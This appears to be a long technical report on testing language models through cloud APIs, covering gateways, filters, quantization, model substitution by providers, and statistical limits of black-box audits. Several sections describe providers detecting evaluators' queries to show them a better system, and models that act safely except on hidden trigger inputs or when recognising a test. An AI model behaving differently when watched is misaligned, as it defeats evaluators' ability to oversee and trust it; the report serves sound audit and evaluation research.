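# Evaluating AI models through cloud APIs when the serving stack is unverified

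## What stands between an evaluator and a model in the cloud

Outside evaluators usually test a large language model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over a network. The evaluator's script sends each prompt to a server that somebody else runs, specifies the model by name, and receives text in reply. After a few thousand prompts, the evaluator grades the answers to get a score for, say, coding ability or willingness to help with a weapon, and lists that score beside the model's name in a table.

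Several organisations can be involved in producing each reply. The *developer* trained the model. The *provider* runs the *endpoint*, the network address and model name that requests go to. The provider may be the developer or a company the developer has never dealt with. The *cloud operator* owns the machines on which the provider's software runs. The *serving stack* is everything between request and reply, and the evaluator sees very little of it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a news report on one attempted remedy, states that a customer cannot confirm which model answered a prompt, and an evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get.

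### One prompt, layer by layer

Suppose the prompt is from a cybersecurity test and asks for the flaw in a short piece of code. The script puts the prompt in a request with a model name, a secret key and some settings.

A request may first go to a *gateway*, an intermediary that forwards requests to one or more providers. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* describes one such service. By default, OpenRouter picks a provider for each request at random, with odds that depend on price, speed and reliability, and tries another if the first fails. Five hundred test questions sent under one model name can therefore end up on several companies' machines. The gateway company controls this step, though OpenRouter lets customers choose a provider and turn off the fallback.

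Next, the provider's front server checks the key, and a load balancer (a program that spreads traffic) picks a group of machines. The provider controls both, and the evaluator normally sees neither. Because the key ties the request to an account, the provider may treat a well-known testing group slightly differently from a new customer. Anthropic's help page for Claude users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, lists "a range of account trust signals" among the things the company is factoring into its safeguards.

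The next layer is input filters, often classifiers, which are models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. A request for a software flaw is likely to trigger them. Several current Claude models have such classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, and harmless security work can set them off. The API returns the refusal as an ordinary successful response, with a code for the policy area (here "cyber"). A customer can also ask the API to pass declined requests to a different Claude model, and for about an hour afterwards the rest of that conversation may go straight to the second model. The provider controls all this, and the evaluator sees the outcome only if the script checks for it. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a real failure at the task. Filters also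 differ between products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 has these classifiers and Mythos 5 does not.

The provider can wrap the text that gets past the filters in further text before the model processes it. It may put a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions, in front. A *chat template* then turns the conversation into one run of text, with markers for who is speaking. The provider controls both, and the evaluator usually sees neither. Even a one-line hidden system prompt can affect an evaluation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three open models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a system prompt saying that each was Meta's LLaMA. This made asking the models who they were a much less accurate way to identify them, although some replies contradicted the planted name.

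A *tokenizer* now cuts the text into *tokens*, numbered pieces that are often words or parts of words. The developer designs the tokenizer along with the model, and the evaluator usually sees only the token count on the bill. That count can change between model versions, even for the same text. A forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, which cites Anthropic's migration guide, gives a figure of up to 1.35 times as many tokens with the newer version. A fixed cap on reply length may then cut off answers that used to fit.

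The request then reaches the model itself. The model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to predict the next token from the preceding ones. *Quantization* means storing these numbers or computing with them at lower precision, such as 8 or 4 bits each instead of the original 16. This reduces the size of a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits to about 35 at 4, but changes its predictions somewhat. The developer produces the weights, but the provider chooses which file to load and at what precision. The evaluator has to trust what the provider says about both, and the provider may not disclose them. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers filter providers by precision, and its list has eleven levels plus "unknown".

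Inference software runs the tokens through the model's weights. It processes requests from many customers together, in a *batch*, to keep the chips busy, and it caches its work on the opening of a prompt to avoid repeating it. The provider configures all of this. The bill may list cached tokens, but it never shows the other requests in the batch, even though batching can slightly alter the results.

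The layer below consists of the chips, commonly graphics processors (GPUs), and the drivers that programs use to control them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes serving Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, with each model spread over tens of chips or more. In a cloud, the software often runs inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that the operator creates so that one physical machine can act as several. Under *shared tenancy*, several customers (tenants) use the same machines, and the operator is responsible for keeping their work separate. The evaluator cannot see this layer unless the provider offers attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded.

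Each pass through the weights ends with a score for every token in the vocabulary, and *sampling* turns the scores into a choice. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*. Near zero, the top-scoring token nearly always wins. At 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values flatten the odds. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of $p_i$: 0 for a certainty, about −0.7 for an even chance, about −4.6 for one chance in a hundred. Many providers also apply a *top-p* cutoff, which keeps only the likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold and discards the tail. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and goes round again until the reply is complete.

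The evaluator can nominally choose the sampling settings, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* notes that the available settings can differ with the model. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same forum post reports that Anthropic's API rejects any request with a non-default temperature, while OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that the setting will have no effect. A script that requests temperature zero therefore returns an error through Anthropic's API but runs through OpenRouter at a temperature the evaluator did not choose. Defaults can also change. Anthropic's *Release Notes* record that in 2025 the company changed its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models at once, without renaming them. Access to log-probabilities, which carry far more information than the text alone, varies by provider. Cai and colleagues found in March 2025 that OpenAI returned them for the top 20 candidates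 at each step, whereas Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service returned none.

Output filters are the last layer between the model and the evaluator. OpenAI offers moderation of both the request and the generated text, and Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply partway through. The provider sets these filters, and when one is triggered, the evaluator sees a truncated answer or a refusal code.

The reply reaches the script with a few labels, including a model name. Anthropic documents its label as the model that produced the message, even when that was a fallback model, which is useful if the provider is honest. An older reference for OpenAI's software library, *chat_completion*, also lists a "system fingerprint" that represents the backend configuration. But the provider's software writes these fields, and nothing in them ties the name to the weights that ran, so a host can report any name.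 An outsider usually cannot check the name either. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes external auditors as typically limited to a fixed user interface, without control over sampling or internal logs.

### Four ways to reach a model

How many parties could alter the result depends on where the evaluator buys access.

| Route | Who runs the inference software | Who could change what answers |
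|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer; in principle, the cloud operator beneath it |
| Large cloud's marketplace | Usually the cloud company, sometimes the developer | Whoever runs inference, and the developer through the software it delivers |
| Third-party host of open weights | The host | The host, its cloud operator, and whoever prepared the file of weights |
| Reseller or gateway | A provider further upstream | The intermediary, through its choice of provider, and everyone upstream |

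Two marketplace products with similar names can have different operators. AWS's *Data protection* explains that on Amazon Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's inference software into accounts that AWS runs and the developer cannot enter. The developer sees no logs there, so it can hardly vouch for what AWS is running on a given day. With "Claude Platform on AWS", by contrast, AWS handles login, access control and billing while Anthropic runs the inference, possibly on a different cloud. Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction between "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" Claude on Google Cloud. Google Cloud advertises its Claude service as one where the customer has no infrastructure to manage, but this also means the customer cannot inspect the infrastructure that serves the model.

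A third-party host serves *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The host chooses the file, precision, template and software, so its deployment has more ways to differ from what the developer intended. But the evaluator can obtain a *reference copy*, a copy of the claimed model that the evaluator runs or otherwise trusts, and compare the deployment with it. An outsider cannot make a reference copy of a *closed-weight* model. Hosts of open weights vary enough that somebody has built a tool to check them. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) mentions this tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which tests third-party deployments of a single model family.

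Resellers are the least transparent case. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to closed models without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time of writing. The researchers then tested 24 endpoints from three popular services with a fingerprinting method, which infers the model from its answers to chosen prompts. Eleven endpoints failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official versions. The researchers do not extend this result to the other 14 services, but it means that some published findings about a named model may describe a different one.

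### Error, economy and deception

A served system can differ from the claimed one because somebody made a mistake. According to Anthropic's postmortem, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for much longer inputs on 5 August 2025. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two other bugs overlapped with it. One could put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other, in a compiler, could exclude the most likely next token, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 that month could therefore have reached a different system depending on the route and the hour, and Anthropic concedes that its own evaluations did not capture the decline.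 Anthropic is the only source for these figures and for its assurance that it never lowers quality because of demand. A simpler risk for hosts of open weights is downloading a broken file in good faith. *Broken on Arrival* documents quantized files in public registries that do not work at all.

A provider can also save money by serving a smaller model from the same family, or the right model at lower precision. Cai and colleagues add that a provider under heavy load may reroute requests to a less busy variant. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls a 4-bit version served in place of a 16-bit one the "cost-relevant same-weights cheat". Whether it is a cheat depends on what the provider advertised, since openly declared low precision is an ordinary product. Plenty of variation is innocent, and *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest hosts also choose their own temperature, cutoffs,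 default system prompt and software, mostly without documenting them. Here, *substitution* means serving a model or precision other than the one claimed.

A provider that deceives deliberately also tries to avoid getting caught. It can use *partial substitution*, sending only a share of requests to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* identifies small shares as the hard case to detect, since they save money but leave most replies unchanged. The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Much of the research on detection assumes that the provider wants to save money. *IMMACULATE* (2026), for instance, assumes a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of requests and never does so at extra cost. That seems reasonable for a discount host, but less so for a provider that wants to look safe to an evaluator and might pay more to show testers a better-behaved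 system than customers get.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether an endpoint gives weak answers because of a bug, a tight budget or a provider that is hiding something, so Zhang and colleagues decline to infer intent even where an endpoint's fingerprint matches a different model. The cause still affects how one should test. Repeated checks have a fair chance of finding a bug, because a bug does not adapt to the tester, but a deceptive provider can change the endpoint's behaviour as soon as it recognises a check.

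What an evaluator holds at the end, then, is a measurement of one endpoint, reached by one route, from one account, over certain dates. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) turned part of the difficulty into a statistical problem: whether an endpoint's replies come from the same distribution as those of a reference model. In the notation of Cai and colleagues, an honest provider is one for which

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$$

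for every prompt $x$ in the range under test, where $y$ is the reply, $P_{\text{spec}}$ belongs to the model as specified and $P_{\text{actual}}$ to whatever is really running. The evaluator samples only the second of these, and only for a while. What licenses calling the result a score of the model?

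## What answers from an API can and cannot establish

Assumptions about the provider do most of that work, and how many of them an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Suppose the cybersecurity test has 500 prompts, and 30 of the replies contain an exploit that works. The evaluator could then write any of these sentences:

- This endpoint returned a working exploit for this prompt on this date.
- It returns one for about 6% of prompts like these.
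- It never writes a self-spreading worm.
- It serves model X.
- Other customers get the same system, and will still get it next month.

The log of requests and replies is enough to support the claim about a single exploit, if readers trust the evaluator's log. The 6% figure also needs a margin of error, which for 500 independent prompts is about two percentage points either way at 95% confidence. This assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of "prompts like these" and that the endpoint stayed the same throughout the run. An evaluator who goes through a gateway has little reason to assume the endpoint stayed the same.

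Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system (one that the tester can only query) without further assumptions, so queries alone cannot show that an endpoint will never write a worm. However, 500 replies without a worm do put an upper limit on how often the endpoint writes one. If it did so for more than 0.6% of such prompts, a run of 500 without a worm would happen less than 5% of the time. That limit applies to prompts drawn the way the evaluator drew them, but somebody who wants a worm will keep rewording the request until something works.

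### Why a dangerous reply proves more than a harmless one

If an API returns a working exploit, the system behind it can produce working exploits, regardless of which weights ran or whether the provider is honest. A harmless reply has many possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, or have it and refuse. A filter may have stopped the request or passed it to a weaker model. The evaluator's prompt may have been poorly written, or the provider may give testers a more cautious system than customers get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that safeguards can hide a model's abilities from evaluators who can test only its commercial version.

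An exploit written by an endpoint sold as model X is evidence about that endpoint, but X's developer could fairly object to seeing it listed under X's name. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) includes undisclosed malicious fine-tuning and hidden system prompts that bypass safeguards among the risks of buying through a reseller. An endpoint altered in either way might write exploits that X, served normally, would refuse to write.

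The provider's motive also affects which results deserve suspicion. Refusals are suspect if the provider wants to look safe, and good answers are suspect if it sells a cheap model under an expensive model's name. A high benchmark score shows that something behind the endpoint could do the tasks for the tester, but it is weaker evidence that a paying customer would have got the same answers.

### Does the endpoint serve model X?

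This claim is a null hypothesis, $H_0$, that the endpoint meets Cai and colleagues' condition for an honest provider, $P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x)$ for every prompt $x$ under test. The alternative hypothesis is that the two distributions differ for at least one of these prompts.

A statistical test on an endpoint's replies either flags the provider as dishonest or doesn't. Its *false positive rate* is how often it flags honest providers, and its *power* is how often it flags dishonest ones. *KBF* (2026), which describes one such test for resellers, treats the false positive rate as the main safety measure because a false accusation does serious harm.

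Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the null hypothesis $H_0$ to a legal presumption, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. Here, the presumption is that the provider is honest. An endpoint that passes the test keeps that presumption, but passing does not show that it serves X, because the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference.

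A mismatch also doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Miao and colleagues define their hypothesis only over the requests they send, and they describe their audit as a check of the endpoint's behaviour, not of the weights. When the replies differ from the reference, the test cannot tell a different model from an added search tool or a rewritten prompt. Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, studied auditors who have ordinary API access and no control over the prompts. Given one log-probability per token, their method could often tell that an API served a descendant of a known model, but not which descendant, and an adversarial system prompt defeated it. They recommend treating such evidence as "triage".

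Partial substitution makes the problem harder. If the provider sends a share $e$ of requests to another model, the evaluator samples from a mixture:

$$P_{\text{actual}}(y \mid x) = (1-e)\,P_{\text{spec}}(y \mid x) + e\,P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x).$$

A smaller $e$ takes more replies to detect, but if $e$ is constant, this is an ordinary sampling problem that a larger budget can solve. However, the provider need not use the same $e$ for every request. Miao and colleagues let it vary with the prompt, the service tier, the load on the system and how likely the request seems to be part of an audit. If $e$ varies with the likelihood of an audit, a larger budget may not help at all.

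### Two worlds, one transcript

A hypothetical honest provider sends every request to the genuine model X, while a dishonest one sends tests to X and everything else to a cheaper model. The dishonest provider identifies tests with a recogniser, a program that looks at each request, including its text, account and timing, and guesses whether it belongs to a test. We assume for now that the recogniser never misses a test.

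The evaluator sends a first prompt. X answers it in both worlds, so the reply has the same distribution in both. The evaluator then chooses a second prompt, perhaps in light of the first reply. Since that reply had the same distribution in both worlds, so does the choice of the second prompt, and X answers again. The same reasoning carries through to the last query, which means that the whole transcript $T$ has one distribution, whichever provider produced it. Any test is a rule that turns the transcript (and perhaps some coin flips) into a verdict. Therefore

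$$\underbrace{\Pr[\text{accuse} \mid \text{dishonest}]}_{\text{power}} = \underbrace{\Pr[\text{accuse} \mid \text{honest}]}_{\text{false positive rate}}.$$

If a provider recognizes test queries and answers them with the genuine model X, a test with a 5% false positive rate will detect the substitution only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. More queries or better-designed ones would not help, because the replies would still match those from a reference copy of X. Log-probabilities don't help either, because, as Cai and colleagues note, the provider can generate them from the genuine model for the queries it has flagged. Meanwhile, every paying customer could be getting the cheaper model. The scheme costs the provider very little, since tests make up a small part of its traffic.

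Evaluators can address this problem with evidence from outside the transcript, such as an inspection or a signed statement from the hardware, or by sending tests that the recogniser can't pick out. How feasible the second option is depends on the test. Cai and colleagues list exact text matching and comparison with known benchmark prompts as ways to spot a test, and both can easily detect a published benchmark. Tests of model identity can be just as easy to spot. Miao and colleagues propose one that asks an endpoint to choose from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, 250 times in all, which few customers do. They acknowledge that a reseller could inspect prompts and send the suspicious ones to the right model.

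A case from outside language models shows that a company may watch its examiners. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a tool for searching the advertisements on Meta's platforms. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for when they investigated scam advertisements, then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements they returned. The regulators found fewer scams, and Meta avoided the expense of checking advertisers systematically.

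A provider may need to fake only a few answers to pass an audit. Godinot and colleagues describe a fairness audit with 400 queries, split evenly between two groups of people, where the gap between the groups is one percentage point over the limit. The provider can pass by changing two answers. If the auditor mixed in 100 queries whose right answers it already knew, their formula gives only about a 39% chance of exposing the change, even if the provider couldn't tell which queries these were.

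One proposal is to make the provider answer a much larger set of queries and commit to its answers. The auditor then reads a hidden subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching a database entry without revealing which one. To be confident of passing, the provider must falsify many more answers, which makes the auditor more likely to catch one. This seems useful against a provider that edits individual answers, if a regulator can impose the procedure. But the provider still knows it is being audited, so it could answer the whole set with a better model, and the hidden subset would show no sign of the switch. The auditor would need answers obtained earlier through the public API to notice the difference.

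### How many queries, if tests pass for ordinary traffic

If the provider can't tell tests from other requests and so makes substitutions in the same share of both, tests can detect the substitutions. The amount of evidence the tests provide is then easy to calculate.

Take the most favourable case, in which the evaluator can always tell a substituted reply from a genuine one. If the provider substitutes a share $e$ of requests independently, the chance that $n$ queries all get genuine replies is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $e$ gives the 95% upper bound after $n$ clean queries:

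$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 queries produce no detected substitutions, this supports the claim that the provider makes substitutions on at most about 1% of such requests. With 3,000 queries, this limit falls to about 0.1%, but no number of queries can reduce it to zero.

In practice most substituted replies look perfectly ordinary. Let $q$ be the chance that a substituted reply contains a *tell*, something that marks it as foreign to model X. Each query then produces a tell with probability $e \cdot q$, and $m$ queries all miss with probability $(1-eq)^m \le e^{-eqm}$ (where the base $e$ on the right is the usual constant, 2.718). To keep the chance of a miss below $d$, the evaluator needs

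$$m = \frac{\ln(1/d)}{e \cdot q}$$

queries. The formula comes from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which uses requests for random numbers and strings as its probes. With $d = 0.05$ and $q = 0.3$, it gives 100 queries for a provider that substitutes 10% of requests and 1,000 for one that substitutes 1%.

These budgets assume that there are no false tells: the genuine model never produces a reply that looks foreign. If it sometimes does, a single tell proves nothing, and the evaluator has to show that tells are more common than they should be. The table compares budgets for a 95% chance of catching the provider. For the last column, the genuine model produces false tells in 5% of its replies and the test has a 5% false positive rate. (Those two figures come from the standard normal approximation.)

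| Share of requests substituted | Every substituted reply has a tell | 30% have one, no false tells | 30% have one, 5% false tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 100 | about 1,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 | about 84,000 |

With false tells, the number of queries needed grows roughly with $1/e^2$ instead of $1/e$, so detecting a share one-tenth as large takes nearly a hundred times as many queries. If a single tell is enough to fail the API, the test's false positive rate over $m$ queries can reach $m$ times the rate of false tells. To keep the false positive rate below 5% over 1,000 queries, the genuine model must produce at most one false tell in 20,000 replies. By the same $3/n$ rule, showing that it does takes about 60,000 replies from a trusted copy of X with no false tells, and someone must do this before a 1,000-query audit is enough.

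If a recogniser catches a share $r$ of the tests, only the remaining $1-r$ can reveal anything, so the audit needs $1/(1-r)$ times as many queries. At $r = 99\%$, the 100-query audit takes 10,000 queries. The number grows without limit as $r$ approaches 100%, and at 100% the two-worlds result applies again.

The formula also assumes that the provider decides separately for each request whether to substitute the cheaper model. A provider that switches every evening could go undetected by 1,000 queries sent in one morning. The bound also applies only to the evaluator's own mix of prompts, so a test without long documents provides little evidence about a provider that substitutes only on those.

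The replies an evaluator receives contain no direct evidence about what other customers get or what the API will serve next month. The evaluator can measure some of this by querying from several accounts and repeating the queries later, but anything after the last query must still be extrapolated. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to give evaluators lasting access to the same model, even after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat a test. This would help with replication, but it wouldn't show what customers get after the update.

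### When the model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently under test even if the provider is honest and serves the same weights to everyone, because the model may respond to some feature that separates test prompts from real ones.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses a model that behaves safely except on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test prompts and a larger share $\delta$ of real ones. Triggers can arise by accident, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that rarely met snow in testing and then goes to a customer in a snowy region. An evaluator who draws test prompts at random needs $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ of them to have a $1-\eta$ chance of hitting a trigger, which is the same formula as the substitution budget. If one test prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, a 95% chance takes about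 30,000 queries.

With fewer queries, estimates of risk in real use can be far off. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation there is some model on which the expected error after $m$ random test prompts is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between trigger inputs and the rest. With 1,000 queries, the same rare trigger, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, this comes to 11 percentage points.

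The result is much weaker for evaluators who choose their prompts. The bound is at most $\varepsilon L/4$, or 0.0025 of a percentage point in this example, which rules out almost nothing. To get a strong result for these evaluators, Srivastava needs a cryptographic trapdoor, a trigger that no feasible search can find without a secret. Somebody could plant one deliberately, but it is less clear that ordinary training would produce anything so well hidden.

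A provider's system for recognising evaluators can use the account, payment details and timing of requests, so an evaluator can make recognition harder by using accounts that nobody links to a testing organisation. This doesn't help if the model itself reacts to the wording of the prompt. Such a model would also pass even a perfect identity check, because the API is serving the genuine weights. Studying the weights directly might reveal the trigger, but only if customers get those same weights.

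### The argument over black-box audits

The best-known argument against relying on a model's replies is a January 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, which predates most of this work. At the time, outside audits of leading closed models were voluntary, and as far as the public knew, auditors mostly got query access. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. The paper calls this claim unsubstantiated.

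Auditors who test a model through an API can't cover every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test cases can fix the outputs on those cases while leaving the flaw in place. With *white-box* access, meaning access to the weights and internal computations, auditors can use the model's gradients to search for inputs that make it fail, or train it a little further to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

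Access to a model's internals can also provide some evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An auditor who sees only replies can collect examples in which the model doesn't pander to conservatives or liberals. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user as conservative or liberal at all. If no classifier can detect this from the internal activity, that is better evidence against sycophancy than a collection of balanced replies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains unsolved.

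Cen and Alur took a more favourable view of black-box access later that year. They consider it the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same training data or architecture, without the weights, could lead to many different models, while queries test the one that people will use. Black-box tests are also easier to standardise and expose fewer trade secrets. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, so the two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. But they also write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice", unlike those from an audit of human recruiters, who could misreport their preferences. In the two-worlds argument, this assumption fails for a model that an auditor reaches through somebody else's server.

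Later work considers how much access suits each decision, rather than whether black-box access is enough. Charnock, Casper and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it in detail. The lowest level is black-box access with minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk. Even this level can include a version of the model without refusals or filters, which would remove several of the innocent explanations for a harmless reply. Practice lags behind these proposals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as often limited to black-box APIs and dependent on the developer's discretion.

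More access doesn't by itself establish which model a provider serves. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors white-box tools through an API, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers to protect them from theft. But the gradients and internal activity would then come from a machine that somebody else runs, just as the replies do. If a provider loaded the genuine model for the auditor and a different one for customers, the auditor's results would still be consistent with one another.

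## How the serving stack changes measured behaviour

An honest provider with the right weights can still change evaluation results. It may run the weights at low precision, batch requests in a way that alters the rounding, or use software with a bug. The measured effects range from a changed phrase in a short biography to the loss of more than four-fifths of a model's tool calls. An evaluator who doesn't know about these causes may attribute their effects to the model itself or to cheating by the provider.

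### Lower precision

Each bit that quantization removes from a weight roughly doubles the gap between the values the weight can take, and with it the typical rounding error. Together these errors shift the token scores slightly, which changes the reply only if two tokens already had close scores.

Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, puts this in a formula. Suppose a model prefers a harmless continuation to a stereotyped one by a margin $m$, and quantization shifts that margin by a random amount of typical size $\sigma$. The chance that the preference reverses is then

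$$\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the margin equals $\sigma$, the chance is 16%, and removing one more bit raises it to 31%. If the margin is ten times $\sigma$, the chance stays below one in a million even after that bit is gone. Ferrara suspects that refusals have wide margins because safety training rewards them directly, whereas training rarely targets the stereotypes a model might volunteer in a long answer. He offers this as an account that fits his data and doesn't claim to have proved it.

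His main experiment compressed Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B in steps from 16 bits per weight to about 1.1, and Google's Gemma-4-31B from 16 to about 2.2. The Qwen model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at every quantized level and picked the unbiased answer to about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. But on open-ended questions in eight languages, an independent judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, found a stereotype in 23.8% of the 4-bit version's answers and 26.6% of the 1-bit version's. One of these questions asks for advice about tenants who are behind on rent, and mentions in passing that some are students and some are middle-aged.

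Ferrara describes increased bias as quantization's main side effect, but these figures hardly support that. They are nearly flat, and they begin at 4 bits, so they don't show how often the uncompressed model produces stereotypes unprompted. With a smaller judge from the Qwen family, the rate did rise, from 4.2% to 7.8%, but that judge flagged far fewer stereotypes overall, so Ferrara calls the increase provisional. His better evidence is from a second set of open-ended prompts, where Claude's count rose from 13.5% at 4 bits to 23.0% at 2 bits. That is a large gap for about 960 answers per level, although he considers this test underpowered too. The study does establish that a model can pass short safety tests and still give biased long answers, and that the choice of judge can change the measured rate severalfold.

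*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six older and smaller models, with at most about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and precision. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality held steady or nearly so. The worst case was a Llama model with a billion weights, compressed to 4 bits with GPTQ. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8, which is odd for a compressed model and suggests that the score wasn't measuring quality very well. All ten cases remained after a second judge model relabelled 11,470 of the replies.

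Size probably explains part of the disagreement. Under the same method, a Mistral model with 7 billion weights lost only 12 points. The compression method seems to matter too. Seven of the ten cases used GPTQ or a similar 4-bit method, AWQ, while the formats that kept 5 bits or more changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. Ferrara tested neither GPTQ nor AWQ. An evaluator can't assume that a compressed model, especially a small one, refuses as often as the original.

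Individual answers can also change while the average score stays the same. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change, which fits Ferrara's picture of narrow margins. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found mixed effects across 13 benchmarks. For example, quantization can make a model less toxic but barely affects the sentiment of its text.

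Even when a provider discloses its precision, the label may not be very informative. Ferrara measured one "4-bit" file at 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" file at 2.8, because some parts of each model stay at higher precision. Such labels overstate the compression, but his article for policy readers, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), states that they understate it by a factor of 3 to 14. In his paper, that factor is how much quantization shrinks a model. If the weights are public, statistical tests against a reference copy can sometimes detect low precision from the replies alone.

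### Rounding that depends on other customers

The same prompt often gets different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total and therefore which token scores highest.

A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order of addition. From left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does an enormous number of these sums for each token, and a tiny difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly tied candidate tokens.

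Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, a common explanation for why a model's output to the same prompt can vary at temperature zero, is mostly not the cause. The software normally used to run a language model doesn't add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU gives bit-for-bit identical results.

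The order of addition changes with the batch size. Each operation runs as a *kernel*, a small program for the chip, which divides up its work according to how much there is. With many requests in the batch, each core can compute whole sums. With only a few, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then adds the partial totals, which changes the order in which the same numbers are added. An evaluator can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment.

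Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Other near-ties between tokens later in the text accounted for the remaining differences.

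Rounding differences affect long replies much more than short ones, because long replies contain more near-ties between candidate tokens and every later token builds on the earlier ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and sometimes a different answer. Changing the number or version of GPUs had similar effects, so two hosts with the same weights and settings can get somewhat different scores.

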